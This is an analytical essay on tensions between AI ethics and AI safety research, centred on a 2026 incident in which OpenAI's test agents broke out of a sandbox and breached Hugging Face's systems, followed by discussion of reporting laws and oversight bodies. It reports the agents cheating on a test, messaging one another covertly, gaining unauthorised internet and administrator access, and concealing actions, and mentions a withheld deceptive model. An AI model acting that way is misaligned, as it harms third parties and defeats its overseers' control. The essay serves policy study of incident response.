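*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) extends the complaint about resources, arguing that policymakers are devoting attention and money to controls for machines that don't exist yet, and that nobody can design such controls in advance. This argument was stronger when safety work dealt mainly with imagined systems, but the deceptive model that OpenAI withheld in September 2026 was a finished product. The paper also warns that the public may come to accept present harms as necessary to prevent a future disaster. That concern applies whether or not the disaster is real.

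### What counts as evidence

Researchers in the two fields might distrust each other even if funding were plentiful, because they expect different kinds of evidence. Ethics researchers usually start from a harm that has happened to identifiable people. Many safety researchers try to prevent events that have never happened, so they have to rely on theory, laboratory tests and estimates of probability.

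*Big bang, low bar* defends the safety side in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As its title suggests, it argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, which almost no present harm from AI could match. But nobody can measure the probability, and if it is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths.

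*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets a higher bar, arguing that the high level of policy concern about existential risk needs equally strong support. It criticises recent versions of one of the two main arguments for that risk, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power and might therefore seek it. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. A low bar is reasonable for deciding to investigate a danger, because unnecessary research would do far less harm than extinction. A law that restricts what millions of people may do needs a better argument, and a stronger one still if it takes priority over harms that have already occurred.

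Safety researchers and engineers also have a complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. They find ethicists' demands too vague to implement. An engineer who hears that a system should be "just" or "inclusive" still doesn't know how to change its training data or objective. The complaint is partly right, and the product managers who couldn't say what "responsibility" looks like would probably agree.

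But the complaint fits ethical principles better than ethics research. Fairness metrics are exact, even if choosing among them is hard, and safety thresholds can be just as vague as ethical principles. Training a model to follow "human values" also requires someone to decide whose values to use, because the training technique can't determine that.

One concern the fields share is how far tests can support claims about safety. Among the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed in the three rare modes, three quarters of those from each field discuss it. Ethics researchers object that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may only be detecting the word "not". A language model identified these themes and nobody checked them independently, but the examples are real and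 the objections are similar.

### The dispute over longtermism

Some of the hostility concerns motives. AI safety has been strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists are drawn to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people who may live in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Prospect magazine, using the philosopher William MacAskill as an example, explains that on this view, if countless people might live in the coming millennia, even a small chance that AI will prevent their existence becomes as high a priority as climate change.

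The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who see something more troubling in this, coined the term TESCREAL for a group of seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, to effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that they came up with the acronym because the same people, such as Nick Bostrom, kept turning up in several of the movements, and spelling out every connection had become unmanageable. Gebru says she was mainly interested in how eugenics influenced why people want to build human-level AI and what they imagine it will do.

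Their critique covers both the people who build such systems and those who warn against them. It raises a fair question about power, since a small group with shared beliefs may be deciding which future everyone else should want. It also helps explain why some ethicists refuse to cooperate. If they think a movement values hypothetical people over poor people living today, joint workshops will not resolve their objection.

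The critique doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because whether a model could evade its developers doesn't depend on who first made the claim or why. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists. The eight billion people in the calculation above are all alive now, and anyone who thinks those people face a serious risk of dying in the next decade has ordinary reasons to object.

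Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, and against caricaturing ethicists as people who deny that AI can do much. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) similarly argues against the picture of two opposed camps. The history of longtermism still matters because it can influence which dangers and futures researchers examine and which they overlook.

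### The camps in autumn 2026

The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. One of those who spoke up was Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which deliberately avoided superintelligence. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

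Gebru gave the opposite account on October 1, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that the heads of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable. She called the result regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she discussed the environmental damage from data centres with Duran (2026) and said the centres aren't really necessary.

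In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to accusations of this kind by pointing out that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he had no job in technology.

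This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, and it refutes the claim that companies invented it to sell products. It is much weaker evidence against Gebru's complaint about liability, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still lobby for rules that suit the company, and a survey of beliefs doesn't measure what lobbyists ask for. Sincere warnings could also crowd out other concerns as much as cynical ones.

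By then the sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Neither Gebru, who objects to companies policing themselves, nor Coxon, who accused his former employer of "gambling with our lives", would leave the decision to the companies. They differ on whether AI systems are dangerous because they work badly or because they work too well. A system can do both, like the capable but deceptive model that OpenAI withheld. The political alliances were just as hard to sort into two camps. Justen mentions an AI bill on which the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side.

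### The case for keeping the fields separate

The most obvious advantage of separate fields is specialisation. Someone who studies which parts of a neural network detect a particular grammatical pattern needs years of training in mathematics and programming. Someone who studies how warehouse workers cope with automated managers needs to understand interviewing and labour relations. If each had to master the other's subject, both would probably do worse work. This division of labour may explain most of the lack of exchange between the fields that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured.

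The distance between the fields also makes criticism easier, because a critic who shares no friends, funders or conferences with safety researchers has less to lose by telling them they are wrong. METR's social ties to employees of AI companies illustrate how closeness can make criticism harder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the fields, but they acknowledge that independent research can preserve ideas that a forced synthesis would dilute, and that confrontation can expose which voices and evidence a field treats as authoritative.

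Some disagreements are also real, and a joint programme might only hide them. One is whether a company should publish a powerful model's weights. Many safety researchers worry that anyone could then remove the safeguards and misuse the model. Researchers concerned with power reply that if the weights stay private, a few companies control who may use the technology and at what price. The company can delay publication or release a weaker model, but it must eventually either publish these weights or withhold them. Both groups could sign a joint statement in favour of "responsible openness" without settling that choice.

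A shared goal can also favour one side without anyone noticing. If ethicists join a project to align models with human values, they may seem to have accepted that these values can form a single target, which some of them dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this danger "false consensus" and want researchers to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values. More evidence could narrow the disagreement about how likely a model is to escape control, but it wouldn't settle how much a present injustice should count against a future catastrophe.

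These arguments are weakest where two safeguards act on the same model. A specialist in adversarial training can ignore the sociology of work with little harm, but not the possibility that the training protects some groups of people less than others. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. When researchers from the two fields do engage with each other, they mostly discuss values and governance rather than the engineering conflicts between their safeguards.

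## Who responds when a safeguard fails

Developers can work on conflicts between safeguards before anyone gets hurt, but after a failure they have less time, and it matters more who knows what and who has the power to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets. The response eventually involved both companies, outside investigators, the European Commission and a United Nations panel.

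OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to cheat by looking for the test's answers, and they inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Nobody had told them to attack another company. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

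### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

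In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and notified JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

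The leaders who handled the July outage had not understood that the agents were communicating, although other employees had seen it in May. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take specialists from several teams. The gap between fields thus also existed, on a smaller scale, inside one company. The warnings were less clear at the time than they look now, since cheating on tests is common among AI models and the agents had not yet broken into another company's servers. OpenAI nevertheless accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

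### Who told whom

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents caused it, and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again; the two match their evidence |
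| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 2 | The EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 21 | The UN panel releases its brief |
| October 14 | The Commission confirms that the AI Office has sent formal requests for information |

Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew it was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about the exposed credentials. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Once the companies shared their findings, they established the link in less than a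 day and took another day to announce it.

Hugging Face also ran into one of the conflicts between safeguards described earlier. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, and they first tried leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The agents under investigation had been running without the usual filters. The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack, though it doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models.

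### Which authorities OpenAI had to tell

A company in OpenAI's position faced three sets of rules on reporting.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident, for example serious harm to health or property, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | A "critical safety incident", which requires physical injury, a catastrophe, or deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same definition as California's |
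| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a body such as the police | An office within the state's financial regulator |
| This incident, during internal testing | Disputed | Arguably not covered | Not in force until January 2027; the same doubt would then apply |

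The American gap follows from the definition, whose four categories Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to catastrophe, so they don't cover a safeguard failure that has caused none. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

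Each part of the fourth category is debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means without trying to hide it. The test was meant to draw out hacking skills, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They also object to the rule's logic because a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether a catastrophe has become more likely, until someone has investigated, and incident reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

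Under EU law, the argument is about which models and activities the AI Act covers. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, and the duty to report had applied since August 2025. But the Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased research prototype that carried out most of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol could be decisive, because the case for a duty to report would be weaker if only the prototype had been involved, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

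A Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident that summer, had both informed the AI Office before the news became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI reported well within the Code's five-day deadline, counting from July 20. It also filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

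The law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and companies don't always report when in doubt. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

### What the authorities could do

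When the breach became public, the AI Office could talk to OpenAI but could not compel it to answer. It gained that power on August 2, with a unit of 36 people to use it, according to The Next Web. It followed its stated practice of trying informal dialogue first. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

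Lawyers dispute whether the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the office's authority. If it does, the EU's most powerful AI regulator can examine a model once customers have it, but not while its developer is testing it with some of the safeguards off.

Less is known about the American response. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Ordinary computer-crime laws do not fit the case well, because they mostly depend on what a person intended, and no person had directed the attack.

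### What the public learned

OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described the more capable model as "pre-release". On July 28 OpenAI (2026) added that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, a detail with legal consequences in Europe. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

Much fuller accounts followed on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

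These voluntary reports gave the public far more information than the state laws would have, since those laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that outsiders needed answered, such as whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before and how long it took to detect the breach. OpenAI's report gives unflattering answers to both. But publishing this much invites more criticism than staying silent, so the next company may disclose less.

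The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better sandboxes would address the first problem but might not contain more capable agents that understand the sandbox and plan around it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

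The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Under California law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An expert could therefore tell the UN that a company had lost control of its system even though the company had no duty to report it in California.

### Who was affected, and what they could claim

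Hugging Face suffered the most harm of any outside organization. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Its staff had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The agents also used credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and in one case copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. On Modal, a cloud platform, agents took over a customer's application and used it to launch further attacks, although Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

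OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and added it to a programme that gives vetted security teams greater access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of the other services. Hugging Face said it would contact affected partners and customers directly, and advised all users to replace their access tokens.

This help was useful, but it did not include compensation. People and businesses can report suspected breaches of the AI Act through an online tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A complaint may lead to an investigation but not to damages. Anyone seeking them has to rely on contract, negligence or data protection law and show a loss, which may be small or hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a "Hugging Face lawsuit", so a court may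 rule on some of these questions.

Ethicists would ask early on who was harmed and who must answer to them. OpenAI's published report focuses on technical lessons, and METR's on how the agents behaved and reasoned. Both are valuable to people who build AI systems, but neither was meant to determine what was owed to a user whose account an agent had entered.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model and delayed some training of its most advanced models. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning to training and evaluation. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. The company calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more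 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol that states which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop an evaluation. This addresses the failure of May and June more directly than the new firewalls do, because the alerts worked then but people decided to carry on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

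Changes outside the company have been slower. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports of unexpected or dangerous behaviour before it causes harm, including from models that no customer has used. The laws would also let agencies investigate and share their findings with those able to act on them. In Europe, Tech Policy Press reported, critics had already warned that draft guidance on incidents in high-risk systems assumed that a single system would fail once. At OpenAI, the agents failed together over several days, each building on what others had found.

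### Why companies underinvest in joint response

Several months before the breach, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argued that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations should respond together when prevention fails. Each policy mostly governs one company's decisions and doesn't tell cloud providers, infrastructure operators or regulators what to expect from that company in a crisis.

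Mengesha attributes this to a collective action problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could maintain a joint response team for $10 million a year, and that the team would prevent $50 million in expected damage. If $45 million of that damage would fall on other companies and the public, the developer would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million. Society would gain a net $40 million, but the developer would have no financial reason to pay for the team. Each company may also hope that its competitors will pay.

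Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When players didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. AI companies face similar uncertainty because they disagree about where the danger lies and don't know how the others would respond to it.

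The theory helps explain why Hugging Face's security team had to manage without emergency access in July, since such access for other companies is a shared benefit that no single provider has much reason to organise. It explains the missed warnings less well, because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks, so the company had a strong interest in stopping them. OpenAI's staff lacked a shared understanding of what they were seeing and a clear rule for acting on it, and money alone would not have supplied either.

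### Exchanging plans in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would describe a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each. Each plan would set out the evidence that would trigger action, the organisation's response and the resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and contradictions, and run exercises. A company with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. A company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

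The proposal borrows from fields where organisations already prepare together. Nuclear safety officials use a seven-level international scale to tell one another how serious an event is. In public health, the International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of determining that an event may be an international emergency. The people involved in both fields know in advance what to report, to whom and in what terms. By contrast, when OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July, there was no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

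The comparison has limits, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. Countries built those systems over decades, often after disasters, and still don't fully carry out the health rules. AI incidents are also harder to classify. A nuclear inspector can measure a radiation release, but experts still disagree about whether the agents at OpenAI deceived anyone.

### Whether it would have helped in July

A registry would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. Mengesha's examples of neglected crises include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and agents that assist in crime, but not agents that break into another company to cheat on a test. A panel might easily have missed that scenario too. A broader scenario, in which agents under test gain internet access without permission, would have been more useful. If OpenAI had promised to stop an evaluation whenever this happened,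 its staff would have had clear grounds to do so in May. But OpenAI could have adopted that rule without a registry, and filing a plan does not ensure that a company's night staff have read it.

A plan would have had clearer benefits after the attack. It could have given Hugging Face immediate access to a commercial model for forensic work and named a contact at every large developer for reports of attacks by unknown agents. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by July 16, so faster contact would have spared it little damage. It would have helped OpenAI more, because OpenAI's evaluations were still running, and on July 19 agents obtained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

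Companies would be reluctant to share much of what a detailed plan contains. A trigger can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities. A description of how a company isolates its agents, or a list of its unrepaired weaknesses, would help an attacker. Lawyers might worry that a promise to stop an evaluation would become evidence of negligence if the evaluation continued. Mengesha adds that vague commitments leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. OpenAI gave outside investigators generous access in August, but by then the breach was public and the company had a reputation to repair.

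Restricting access to the most sensitive plans would reduce some of these risks, and the promises that would have helped most in July would have revealed very little. For example, a developer could promise to search its own evaluation logs within a day whenever another company reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. Under that promise, OpenAI's staff would have begun looking for their own agents by July 17, the day they contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data.

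## Bodies and proposals meant to coordinate the three

Nobody has set up Mengesha's registry, but governments and researchers have created several bodies that connect ethics, safety research and regulation. Most of them collect evidence, but very few can require anyone to act on it.

| Body | What it takes in | What it produces | What it can compel | Part of coordination it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
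| UN Scientific Panel | Published research | A yearly report; short briefs | Nothing | Exchange of evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | The Panel's report; the views of governments and others | A summary by its co-chairs | Nothing | Exchange of evidence |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research on general-purpose AI | A yearly report | Nothing | Exchange of evidence; some shared terms |
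| EU AI Office | Companies' documents; incident reports; expert alerts | Requests, evaluations, proposed fines | Makers of general-purpose models must answer it | A named authority for these models |
| EU AI Board | National authorities' experience | Opinions and recommendations | Nothing | Shared terms |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts' knowledge of models | Advice; alerts about systemic risk | Nothing directly | Exchange of evidence |
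| EU advisory forum | Views of industry, academia and civil society | Opinions | Nothing | Exchange of evidence |
| National fundamental-rights authorities | Complaints; suppliers' documents | Findings under their own laws | Access to documents on high-risk systems | A named authority for harms such as discrimination |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies choose to share | Test results and research | Nothing | Exchange of evidence |
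| UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Questions that concern several regulators | Joint advice and statements | Nothing itself; its members enforce their own laws | Shared terms; an informal way to settle conflicts |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Research papers | Conferences | Only its own programme | Exchange of evidence |

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

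The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which examined the Hugging Face breach, covers much more than incidents. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They summarise existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The resolution doesn't let them demand information from a company or a government.

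The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a deliberately mixed membership. Its *Panel Members* lists experts whose backgrounds range from core technical AI and safety to policy and ethics. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report. The other, Maria Ressa, is a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who campaigns for press freedom and reliable information. Their statements in July 2026, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), reflected these different backgrounds. Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, and Ressa warned that the forces driving AI would not deliver its benefits.

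The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) begins with eight cross-cutting findings and then covers seven domains, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. It mostly lists the fields' concerns side by side. In the security chapter, the Panel classes bias as an "alignment" risk, meaning that an AI system's behaviour diverges from human goals, and lists it next to deception and loss of control. In the passages on human rights, the Panel describes biased AI as leading to discrimination, which most countries prohibit, and the remedies include impact assessments and better access to justice. The Panel never connects the two accounts, so a minister who read both would not learn whether a hiring tool that marks down women needs a different training method, a lawsuit or both.

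The report is better when it follows one harm across the fields. The best example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts. The Panel links it to people's preference for agreeable answers and to cases in which a chatbot encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. It also notes that attackers can exploit sycophancy and that almost no rules cover it. Another example is that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, which is both a safety failure and an injustice. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

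A later brief from the Panel, published in November, suggests a practical way to join the two concerns. According to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages, and test sets written with native speakers would let countries check systems for themselves. Safety researchers and ethicists could both use the results.

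The Panel says less about conflicts between safeguards. It doesn't consider, for example, how protecting the privacy of training data can make a model less accurate for small groups. It does describe the trade-off over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A country that uses one can keep sensitive data within its borders, and the developer can't cut off its access. But other people can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. The Panel leaves the choice to governments, as its mandate requires.

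The Panel also works much faster than the bodies it resembles. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report four months later, whereas the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years over each cycle of assessments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes that cycle in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. The governments' involvement gives them a reason to accept the result, though it has also drawn the IPCC into politics.

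Developing countries wanted a modest link of this kind for the AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. Oweke is less sure about the Panel's independence from industry, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The short briefs also undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Governments discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The first, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Bringing in so many countries is an achievement, since the Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

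The Dialogue's programme divided the subject much as the Panel's report does. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists social, economic and ethical implications as one theme, and capacity-building and safe AI as others. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the sessions on implications and capacity-building were scheduled for the same time. The Dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs, which no government has to follow. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could matter more, because its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities.

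### Whether the Panel hides human responsibility

The sharpest criticism of the preliminary report concerns its language. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces how people gradually disappeared from official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act followed that revision but kept the idea that somebody designs the system to operate with some autonomy. The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning a designer or an objective.

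Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere" and argues that the Panel's findings reflect it. For instance, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", although companies trained them on people's ratings of their answers and chose to release them. A government that relies on the Panel for evidence might then ask what AI does without asking who built it that way.

Some of the criticism goes too far. The report explains that models can memorise benchmark answers, reach the top of the scale or recognise that they are in a test, yet Salvaggio accuses the Panel of relying on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. The Panel also addresses the role of companies, noting that private firms often make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, that developers set their own risk thresholds, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio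 welcomes a similar sentence, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but treats it as an exception.

The point about wording still stands, and it affects the third part of coordination, a named party responsible for each risk. A regulator who reads that "chatbots developed sycophancy" can't tell whom to contact, but could if the sentence said "companies rewarded chatbots for pleasing users." A company's lack of intent doesn't remove its responsibility for what its system did. OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it chose to run them with some safeguards off.

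The Panel doesn't seem to have answered Salvaggio publicly. Its September announcement about that incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), has the same weakness. It states that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them.

### What the International AI Safety Report left out

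Governments already had a shared assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report, when the UN Panel began work. The report draws on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that careful analysis is especially useful there because uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the Panel's work.

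Two bodies with the same chair divided the work, so this is a fair test of coordination by agreement. The Panel covered most of what the Safety Report had dropped.

| Topic dropped in 2026 | Treatment in the UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|
| Bias | Covered in several chapters, as discrimination, as poor service in many languages and as an alignment risk |
| Privacy | Covered as a human right under pressure from surveillance and data collection |
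| Environment | A short finding on energy, water, minerals and waste; the Panel plans a separate brief |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions |

Together, the two reports barely cover copyright. The Panel mentions that clear law on copyrighted training data attracts investment, and asks how copyright rules will adapt to models that change every week. It doesn't discuss the writers and artists whose work the models learned from, or name copyright as a subject for future briefs. The Safety Report came out in February and the Panel's report not until July, so for five months neither publication's latest edition covered the four topics.

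The handover worked as well as it did partly because the Panel and the Safety Report have people in common. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

Bengio helped to lead the EU's Code of Practice, the Safety Report and the Panel, but the three use "systemic risks" differently. The Code classes cyberattacks and loss of control as systemic risks. The Safety Report uses the term for effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The Panel applies it to sycophancy and to collusion between AI agents. An official who searched the Safety Report under that heading for evidence on "systemic risk" in the legal sense would therefore look in the wrong chapter.

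Roytburg and Miller had criticised international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting bias and fairness. They cited the 2025 edition, which did address bias. Their criticism fits the 2026 edition much better because of the change of scope.

### The bodies around the EU's AI Act

The EU has the only arrangement in the table that connects outside evidence to an authority with power over the makers of AI models. That authority, the AI Office, has begun to use its powers, with requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Alongside it, the AI Act set up an advisory forum, a panel of independent scientists and a Board with one representative from each member state. The forum includes companies, academics and civil society, with permanent seats for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and the standards bodies.

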